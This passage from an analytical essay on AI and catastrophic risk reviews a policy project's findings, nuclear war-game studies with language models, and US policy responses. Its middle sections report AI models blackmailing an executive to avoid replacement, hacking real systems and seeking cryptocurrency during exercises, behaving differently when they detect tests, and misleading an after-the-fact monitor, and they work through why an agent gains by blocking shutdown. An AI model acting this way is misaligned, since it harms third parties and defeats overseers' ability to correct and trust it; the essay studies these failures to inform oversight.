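Part of the difference from Payne's results is due to his longer games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 15 turns would use them at least once in about 25% of games, since 1 − 0.981¹⁵ ≈ 0.25. That is still far below the rates in Payne's tournament, so the design of the games or the choice of models must account for much of the rest.

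The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows answers to vary, which explains some of the inconsistency. But an official who asked a model once would not know that it might answer differently if asked again.

Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend a nuclear option when advising North Korea. The test cannot show whether this reflects a stereotype or a reasonable view of North Korea's position. It has no correct answers, and in some scenarios a threat might be the best choice. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, and neither shows that any government takes nuclear advice from a language model. But they give good reason to test a model repeatedly, under time pressure and with different wording,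 before anyone considers using it for such advice.

### Treaties, hotlines and a channel to China

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, five days before FAS's second nuclear roundtable. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Without a limit, a country that fears its rivals will use AI to find its missiles can respond by deploying more. The loss of inspections also makes each side depend more on its own intelligence, which analysts increasingly process with AI. Kimball warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with more deployed strategic weapons and "more usable" tactical ones.

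A similar treaty for AI would be hard to verify. In his background paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda argued that computing power is a poor equivalent of the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors measure, because an AI system's danger also depends on its data, design and training. Participants therefore preferred small steps, such as agreeing on terms, sharing testing methods and holding regular talks between experts.

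Hotlines are an older way to build confidence. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A leader who receives a warning can use it to ask what is happening, and a government whose system has malfunctioned can say so. But the call helps only if it gets through and the leaders believe each other. FAS mentions CATALINK, a proposal for a crisis network that would keep working when others failed. Because AI can now imitate voices, such a network would also need a reliable way to verify who is speaking.

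In Lima in November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding and doesn't define control. Participants at FAS's first roundtable suggested unofficial talks with Chinese experts about the risks, and FAS recommended dedicated government channels, beginning with work on shared terminology. Chatham House proposed extending the Lima agreement to all nuclear-armed states and reviving talks on strategic stability.

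The clearest result so far has been more declarations. In early 2025, FAS counted four of the five major nuclear powers, all but Russia, as having promised human control. Jensen and colleagues counted seven states, including Russia, India and Pakistan, though they may have used a looser standard. Progress on regular talks seems to have been slower, since FAS was still recommending them in March 2026. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reported that Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican in July urged world leaders to halt the arms races in both AI and nuclear weapons.

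In a US–China channel, each government could start by asking whether a warning from the other's sensors can lead to a launch without a human decision. Each could answer without revealing secret designs. Neither could fully verify the other's reply, but a clear denial would at least give officials something to weigh against their worst assumptions. The two governments could also agree in advance how to report a malfunction. In Payne's games, when a model's move escalated by accident, its opponent saw the attack but had no information that it was an accident.

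## AI systems as a threat in their own right

FAS also considered AI systems that might act against the wishes of the people who build and run them. Such systems could cause harm without anyone following their advice, whereas a language model that recommends a nuclear strike does harm only if someone acts on the recommendation. In the extreme case, called loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop a system.

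In its final report, FAS argues that weaknesses in AI may themselves create a threat, whereas the usual formula for risk treats a threat as someone who exploits a weakness. Flawed training could give a system aims that nobody intended, poor oversight could leave those aims undetected, and broad access to data and computers could let the system act on them. FAS attributes the strongest version of this idea to the autonomous-power camp and does not estimate its probability.

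### What counts as AGI

FAS's September 2025 session was about AGI, and participants spent much of the day discussing what the term means. In a background paper, Stephenson included AI research in the mental work at which AGI would match skilled people. Artificial superintelligence would surpass people at nearly all mental work.

Others use the terms differently. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term". Participants offered three more definitions, according to FAS's memo. One described AGI as mental labour that a company can expand by adding computers, another as "deception machines" that leave governments unable to trust what they see, and a third as a system that greatly speeds up AI research. Any of these could arrive years before the others.

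Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead proposed a scale that runs from "emerging" AI, which matches an unskilled person, to "superhuman" AI. The levels in between match a median skilled adult, the top 10% of people and the top 1%. But a system with uneven abilities might be superhuman at mathematics and only emerging at running a shop.

FAS recommended watching for particular abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods. This is a useful way to judge whether people can keep control of AI systems, because a system that fails at ordinary work like running a shop may still be capable of something dangerous, like hacking a bank.

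Participants disagreed about timing too. Some expected AGI within the decade, others in ten to twenty years, and a few thought the idea too incoherent to deserve officials' attention. Stephenson's paper noted that AI had a 50% chance of completing a software task about two hours long, and that if the trend continued it might manage month-long tasks by 2030. By June 2026, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. This is only one kind of work, but it suggests that AI has improved faster than the extrapolation implied.

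The memo also reports that participants doubted the United States and China were pursuing the same goal, since China's "AI Plus" strategy stresses adoption and aims for 90% of the economy to use AI by 2030. They thought rivalry between companies was driving the pace of AI development more than governments were. FAS distinguishes escalation over AI, in which a state takes drastic steps to stop a rival from getting ahead, from escalation through AI, in which military AI systems cause a clash. Rivalry between companies or between countries also gives developers a reason to release systems they don't fully understand.

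### The argument for power-seeking

The theoretical case for expecting trouble has four premises:

- Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want.
- A capable system may therefore learn goals that its developers did not intend.
- Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down.
- The people overseeing the system may not notice in time.

Stand-in goals often go wrong in simple systems. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points. The boat circled in a lagoon without ever finishing the race, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a system with such defects would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. Their objection is convincing for failures that people can see, but if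 evaluators reward whatever looks right to them, the faults that survive training will tend to be the ones they overlook.

A model may also understand what people want and still not act accordingly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 produced justifications for price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Critics can accept this and still think dangerous goals are unlikely, because developers train language models on human writing and then train them to be helpful. A model may also have no lasting goals. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, replies that companies have strong incentives to build systems that plan and pursue objectives, because such systems are useful. Even a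 goal that lasts for only one task can do damage if the task is long and the system has enough access.

The claim about resources and shutdown goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took care, because it can't win games while off. Bostrom generalised this into a list of "instrumental" goals, which are useful for almost any final goal.

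Suppose an agent counts only finishing its task as success. Left alone, it has a 90% chance of finishing, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it accepts this, it finishes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. If it blocks the shutdown and runs a 10% risk that someone will catch and stop it, it finishes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so it has an incentive to block the shutdown. That incentive doesn't depend on the task, which was Omohundro's point.

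The same calculation supports the best objection, which is that good monitoring and training can remove the tendency to seek power. If the risk of getting caught is 30%, an agent that resists shutdown finishes its task only 63% of the time, so it does better by accepting shutdown. An agent that counts disobedience as failure has no reason to resist at any level of risk. Carlsmith replies that the incentive grows with ability, because a more capable system is more likely to resist without getting caught.

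Developers can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning, examining its internal workings and using other AI systems to monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception by AI an engineering problem that such methods can address. FAS warns that if training rewards behaviour that passes inspection, a system may learn to pass inspections while keeping its faults.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith put numbers on a longer version of the argument. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

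| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build capable systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
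| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The figures being multiplied are careful guesses, and the total is very sensitive to them. Changing the third, fourth and fifth figures all to 80% would give about 25%, while changing them all to 20% would give about 0.4%. Breaking the argument into steps lets people find out where they disagree, though it doesn't settle the size of the risk.

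### A simulated insider

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model's goal conflicted with the firm's new direction, and it read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

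*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises this kind of research by comparing it to studies in the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning sign language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that it had mostly copied its teachers. The paper argues that researchers on AI "scheming" make similar mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, describing models as if they had human motives, and often lacking a clear hypothesis or a proper comparison.

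Part of this criticism does not apply to the blackmail study. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model attempted blackmail, so those two features did affect behaviour. But the researchers had shown the model a compromising secret and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. A model trained on a great deal of fiction may have resorted to blackmail because that was the obvious way to continue the story.

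That would make little difference to the executive, who would receive the same email either way. It does matter for prediction. The study shows that models in 2025 could blackmail someone and were inclined to under contrived pressure, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model would do so in an ordinary office.

### When models reached real systems

In 2026, several models did harm outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases in July, and the company added a fourth in September. In each case, a model had to retrieve secret data from a simulated network. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a contractor's set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

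| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository and entered a security company's live database | Mostly explained them away |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Tested them, but at first concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records | Recognised them, but assumed the company was part of the exercise |
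| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic first described these as close to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment, concluding that it had relied too much on the models' own account.

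Mythos 5 changed its mind the most. Its run lasted 1,881 actions, and it reached the internet after about 30. Fifteen outside computers installed its malicious software, and all of them probably belonged to security companies that examine new packages. Anthropic's researchers later showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this about only 1% of them.

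The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, changing the information it received. With signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it continued with unauthorised actions in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. When an explicit message stated that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

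Instructions also lost their effect quickly. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic calls this momentum and also found it in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, and the evidence fits. The models kept working on the assigned exercise, did not hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. METR sorts incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and by how deceptive it was. These incidents went far beyond the intended task, with little sign of deception. They were also not cases of lost control, since the repository removed the malicious package within an hour.

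Still, part of Mythos 5's behaviour resembles what Omohundro predicted. Its task had nothing to do with money, but it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could open the email account it needed to publish the software. The model did not try to avoid shutdown, so the incident supports only the part of the claim that concerns resources, and on a tiny scale.

In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But a model can mislead a monitor without intending to. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

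Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity, closely reviewed 9.2 million of them, and found only these four incidents, covering seven runs. Seven in 481 million is not the failure rate, however, because most of the runs searched gave the model no opportunity to reach the internet.

A test by the AI Security Institute, which deliberately allowed internet access, gives a better idea of what a model does when it has the opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one run the model used fake accounts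 to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. A faulty connection can't explain these cases, but they still differ from ordinary use because safeguards were missing and the model had been told to hack something.

In July, OpenAI also disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thinks Anthropic avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. Anthropic's four incidents each involved one copy of a model working alone, so they provide little evidence about what large groups of agents might do.

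Most of the detailed evidence about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models. It relied heavily on AI to classify the results and could not check every classification by hand. But it published the full Mythos 5 record and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's conclusions were also less flattering than its first account, which makes them easier to believe.

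### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can change how it behaves. In the blackmail study, Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test.

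To see why this weakens reassuring results, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency that would appear in 5% of runs, and testers run it 100 times and see nothing wrong. If the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, a harmful one would pass all 100 runs only 0.6% of the time, so the clean result lowers the chance that it is harmful from 10% to less than 0.1%. Now suppose a harmful model recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in them. It would pass all 100 runs about 78% of the time, so the same result lowers the chance only from 10% to 8%.

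More realistic tests help more than extra tests of the same kind, which help slowly because the model recognises most of them as tests too. In its final report, FAS cites work at OpenAI that tries to avoid the problem by testing models on material from real use.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the blackmail study, models were more restrained when they believed they were being tested. But in the hacking exercises, they were more reckless when they said they believed they were in a simulation, perhaps because attacking is the right thing to do in an exercise. Tests may therefore exaggerate the danger as well as hide it.

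Recent improvements in AI models' behavior are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was correct in this case. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about why newer models behave better. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could greater awareness of being tested, in which case the improvement may not carry over to real use.

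The same uncertainty affects broader claims of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against people's intentions was low. It reasoned that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from their known faults was low, that severe unknown faults were unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain what remained. One weakness it listed in this argument was that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

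METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

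The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues assess how much confidence Anthropic's evidence deserves, and offer no new evidence of what models can do or are inclined to do. Their conclusion is uncomfortable because a judgement based on models' limited ability has to be made again for every stronger model.

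### Is an AI system like a human insider?

FAS compares a highly capable AI system to an insider threat, meaning an employee who abuses the access that comes with the job. Such employees are dangerous because they already have passwords and know how the organisation works. An AI agent with access to a company's email, code and cloud accounts is in much the same position. FAS concludes that organisations should treat failures to control AI as security problems and include access limits, monitoring and shutdown procedures in their defences.

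Organisations are well advised to give an agent only the permissions its current task requires, keep records that the agent can't alter, and require approval for anything irreversible. They can do this without knowing whether the agent has harmful goals, is careless or has misunderstood its instructions.

The comparison explains less well why AI systems cause harm. People who betray an employer usually do it for money, out of resentment or for a cause. The 2026 incidents look more like overzealous work. Opus 4.7 resembles a locksmith who is hired to test one firm's doors and breaks into another firm with the same name. Security staff who look only for disloyalty would miss this kind of threat.

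Employers also rely on background checks and the threat of prison. Nobody can imprison a model, and the closest equivalent to a background check is a test, which the model may recognise as a test. In other ways, an AI system is easier to investigate than a person. For example, Anthropic could replay Mythos 5's decisions many times with different evidence, which is impossible with a human spy.

The comparison is most misleading when the safeguard is a second approval. Two copies of the same model, like two warning systems that depend on one AI model, may well share a fault that two employees would be unlikely to share. An organisation that uses AI to check an AI agent's work should therefore use a different model, preferably from a different developer, and have a person approve any action that cannot be undone.

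## What the project recommends to governments

In the last chapter of its final report, FAS proposes what the US government should do about these risks. It starts with a foundation, a government with enough staff, money and technical skill to understand AI. It then adds five groups of measures, which it calls pillars and intends as layers of defence.

| Part of the plan | Main aim | What it should mainly lower |
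|---|---|---|
| Foundation: government capacity | Let officials judge AI for themselves | All three factors |
| 1. Testing and early warning | Learn what AI can do before it causes harm | Uncertainty about all three |
| 2. Models and computing power | Keep dangerous abilities away from attackers | Threat and vulnerability |
| 3. Deployment | Control how organisations use AI | Vulnerability and consequence |
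| 4. Favouring defence | Give defenders better tools, sooner | Threat and vulnerability |
| 5. Resilience | Limit the damage when prevention fails | Consequence |

FAS's booklet for policymakers sets out much the same plan as six recommendations, because it separates early warning from testing.

### Government capacity and CAISI

FAS wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to grow until it can run its own tests quickly, so that officials depend less on what AI companies tell them. It also suggests a government-funded research centre run by an outside organisation. Ordinary federal hiring is too slow for a crisis, so FAS proposes creating a National AI Reserve Corps and signing contracts with outside experts who already hold security clearances.

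Companies would give agencies access to their models and report incidents through channels that protect trade secrets. FAS cites Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear safeguards as a good example. Governments would exchange test results and warnings. Civil servants would use AI under rules that limit its use in surveillance, law enforcement and military decisions.

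CAISI is far from this. The Trump administration, which now calls AI "super intelligence", has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) that Arvind Raman would run the centre while also heading its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the end of September, the teams that assess frontier models and manage partnerships with AI companies were not hiring, according to NIST (2026).

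CAISI also has to rely on companies' goodwill. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to tests before release. Such agreements work while companies benefit from them, but a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

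Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the link will bring the centre more money and attention.

The same article, which ABC News carried on 8 November, goes too far in stating that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. NIST lists later publications, including guidance on incidents in October and a draft on measuring uplift in November. But guidance on how to test models does not replace test results, and Congress had been asking since August why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped.

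A law could make the centre's future more secure. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish it in law and authorise funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

### What a test has to establish

FAS uses the abbreviation TEVV for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Suppose an army buys software that finds missile launchers in satellite images.

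- **Testing** means running the software under set conditions, for instance on 1,000 images, and recording what it finds.
- **Evaluation** means judging those results and other evidence against criteria, such as how many launchers it may miss.
- **Verification** means checking that the software meets its specification. FAS sums this up as "did you build the system right?"
- **Validation** means checking that it suits its real purpose, or "did you build the right system?"

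The software could pass verification by finding 95% of launchers, as the contract requires, but fail validation because the contract didn't mention decoys, which the enemy would use in a war.

FAS also argues that many AI benchmarks have weak construct validity, meaning they poorly measure what they are meant to. It warns that officials who treat a benchmark score as a general measure of ability will misjudge the risk.

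Researchers have used GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to study how well language models reason. To solve a problem, a model must also read the question correctly and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer may not be due to poor reasoning. A right answer may come from memory if the problem was in the training data. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) concludes that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics but that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

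Bean and colleagues also reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts sharing the work:

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
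| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, which is common for ideas such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept.

The lack of statistics matters because small differences in scores may be due to chance. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −7 to +15 points, assuming the results are independent. An official would therefore have little basis for restricting only the higher-scoring model.

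The review supports FAS's general claim, with some caveats. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A test can also be valid even if its creators never explained why. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released but didn't publish at these conferences, and those probably include many tests of dangerous abilities.

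*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of psychology's long-standing checks of construct validity to AI. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity can be hard to establish for language models because a stronger model tends to do better at nearly everything.

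Even a valid test of ability may be a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on written questions, but novices who could use it did not clearly do better in the laboratory. FAS therefore wants evaluators to start from a particular route to harm, find the steps that stop most attackers, and measure how much AI helps with those steps. It also wants them to test people and AI together, under pressure and with an opponent trying to make the system fail. FAS recommends tests for deception and resistance to shutdown as well, although the results can be misleading if models detect that they are being tested.

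NIST is working on several of these problems. In August 2026 it published a draft method for organisations to design their own tests, which ANSI describes as an alternative to one-size-fits-all testing in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on how to measure uplift. NIST acknowledged in an earlier draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

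### Turning a warning into a decision

FAS wants the government to track signs of which view of AI is closest to the truth. The signs it suggests include chip production, data-centre construction, how much different industries use AI, and how much AI research can be done by AI systems alone. If companies kept building data centres but few customers found AI useful, the mirage view would look stronger.

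Measurements are of little use if nobody acts on them, a problem that FAS calls "dashboard theater". In the booklet, FAS recommends a small set of indicators "tied to decision points". But it gives no example of a threshold and what should happen when AI crosses it, and the final report leaves open which indicators should trigger action.

Under such a rule for cybersecurity, CAISI might test each new frontier model 20 times on a well-defended practice network, with the model's safeguards switched off. If the model broke in at least ten times, its developer would have to give selected hospitals, utilities and software makers 60 days to use it for defence before releasing it to the public.

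The test would sometimes give the wrong result. A model that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run would still trigger the restriction in about 5% of such tests, and one that succeeds 70% of the time would avoid it in about 2%. More runs would reduce both errors but cost more. The test would also need regular replacement. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's hardest network in every run, so testers can no longer use that network to distinguish it from a stronger model.

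The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for a response. Suppose officials would consider an AI agent dangerous once it could complete software tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and that they need 14 months to prepare. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will double twice in that time, so the threshold has to be set at 40-hour tasks. If it doubles every three and a half months, the threshold has to be set at ten-hour tasks. In general, the threshold equals the dangerous level divided by 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time). Officials who can respond faster can therefore wait for better evidence.

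A company facing a restriction has a reason to make its model look weaker, so an independent body should run the test. CAISI could not currently impose the rule, because developers can decline to take part.

### Controlling models, uses and access

The second pillar, on models and computing power, relies on acting early. One developer can protect a model's weights before release more easily than thousands of customers can deal with a theft. FAS supports limits on advanced AI chips and stricter security requirements for more dangerous models. It also recommends research on keeping models' reasoning readable and on "unlearning", an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Developers would have to publish safety plans that state which abilities trigger extra safeguards. FAS admits that such controls are brittle, especially once other people have the weights.

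The third pillar, on deployment, would base the rules on how an organisation uses a model. A ministry using a chatbot to draft letters would face few requirements, but an army using the same chatbot to help choose targets would need an independent evaluation, records of what the system did, and a tested way to continue without it. The people who approve its recommendations would need enough time, information, authority and training to reject them. FAS also recommends that governments avoid adding AI to tightly coupled systems without a strong reason, and that they set up a national centre to collect reports of accidents and near misses.

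The fourth pillar aims to help defenders benefit from AI before attackers do. The government would pay for tools that find and repair software flaws, and support biosecurity safeguards such as DNA screening. Low-risk defensive tools would be widely available, but only trusted defenders would get the most dangerous abilities. When a restriction can't last because rivals will soon catch up, developers would release the model in stages, starting with defenders.

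Giving access to more defenders increases the risk of a leak. If each organisation has an independent 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 organisations and 63% with 1,000. A short list is safer, but it will tend to favour large companies over small hospitals that are easier to attack. FAS recognises the danger of favouritism and suggests reviewing the restrictions and setting end dates for them, but it does not say who should qualify.

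Resilience, the fifth pillar, helps in an emergency whether or not AI caused it. For example, a hospital that can restore its records in two days instead of ten will suffer less from an attack. FAS recommends backups, separate networks, public health surveillance, crisis hotlines and plans for informing the public. It wants officials to rehearse extreme cases, including an AI-driven computer worm and a loss of control over an AI system, so that they know beforehand who has the legal power to act. It also wants ways to shut down AI agents and reverse what they have done. FAS warns against using resilience as an excuse to neglect prevention.

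NIST, NSA and CISA have since published federal advice on part of this. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, including monitoring agents, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting, and notifying the government. The advice covers significant actions that break an operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker ordered. That definition would probably include the Claude incidents of 2026, in which models attacked real systems during exercises. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer can still choose not to report an incident unless another rule requires it.

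### Does the plan suit all three views?

In the booklet, FAS describes its recommendations as "designed to hold across different views of AI's future". But in the final report, it acknowledges that each pillar's value depends on which view is right, and it aims its recommendations mostly at a future in which AI is something between a normal technology and an autonomous power.

The claim is convincing for government expertise, testing and resilience. People who think AI is mostly hype can use tests to expose products that don't work. Those who expect AI to spread slowly can use them to decide when a hospital or army should rely on it, and those who fear autonomous systems can use them as a warning. But these groups would spend the money differently. With $10 million a year, CAISI may have to choose between checking the software that agencies buy and looking for deception in frontier models.

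The conflict is sharper over access. The normal-technology and autonomous-power camps disagree about publishing model weights, and people in the mirage camp may see restrictions as free advertising for companies that call their products too dangerous to release. FAS would deny most people access to the highest-risk abilities by default, which sides with the autonomous-power camp on those abilities. It does not settle how to weigh the benefits of open models against the risk of misuse.

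AI for defence also creates a conflict. An agent that repairs flaws in a power grid needs access to the grid's computers. In the normal-technology view, the agent is a tool that people can manage with tests and permissions. People who fear loss of control may see it as a potential insider threat with access to critical infrastructure. Speeding up defensive AI can therefore work against FAS's own advice to avoid brittle, tightly coupled systems.

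A measure that does some good whichever view of AI is right may not be the best choice. In an invented example, a resilience programme is worth 3 points under every view. Strict limits on access lose 1 point if AI is a mirage and 2 if it is normal technology, but gain 10 if autonomous systems are coming. An official who gives the three views probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% should prefer resilience, because the limits are worth only 0.6 points on average. With probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, the limits are worth 4.1 points and become the better choice. When money or political attention is short, officials therefore have to judge where AI is heading.

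### Priorities, costs and responsibilities

FAS describes the five pillars as mutually dependent, does not rank them, and wants work on all of them to proceed together. The final report's conclusion lists the areas where risk reduction is "most tractable", but the list includes government capacity and all five pillars, which is the whole plan. FAS comes closest to setting an order when it calls government capacity "foundational" and measurement "an immediate task".

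The plan gives no cost for any measure and assigns few measures to a particular agency. CAISI would do much of the testing, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have an important role in strengthening networks. In the booklet, FAS adds that CAISI should lead or own many of the activities for high-risk models, such as access controls and incident reporting. But the summary of the plan in the final report contains 23 unanswered questions, including where government expertise should be housed and what authority and resources it needs.

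Congress cannot fund "a stronger CAISI" without an amount, though a broad report can reasonably leave such details to later work. Matching the British budget would cost roughly another $70 million a year, about 0.1% of the average annual amount the United States plans to spend on replacing its nuclear forces.

That would be a good place to start, along with incident reporting and basic cybersecurity for hospitals and utilities. All three camps have reason to support these measures, which would produce evidence or protection within a few years. Restrictions on access need more care because they burden legitimate users, but they can't wait until last, because nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.

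### The accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

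The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed on the deadlines in December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), and boards will begin reviews in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

New York, California and Illinois have gone further by passing laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law.

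| Measure | Status | Main requirements for developers |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
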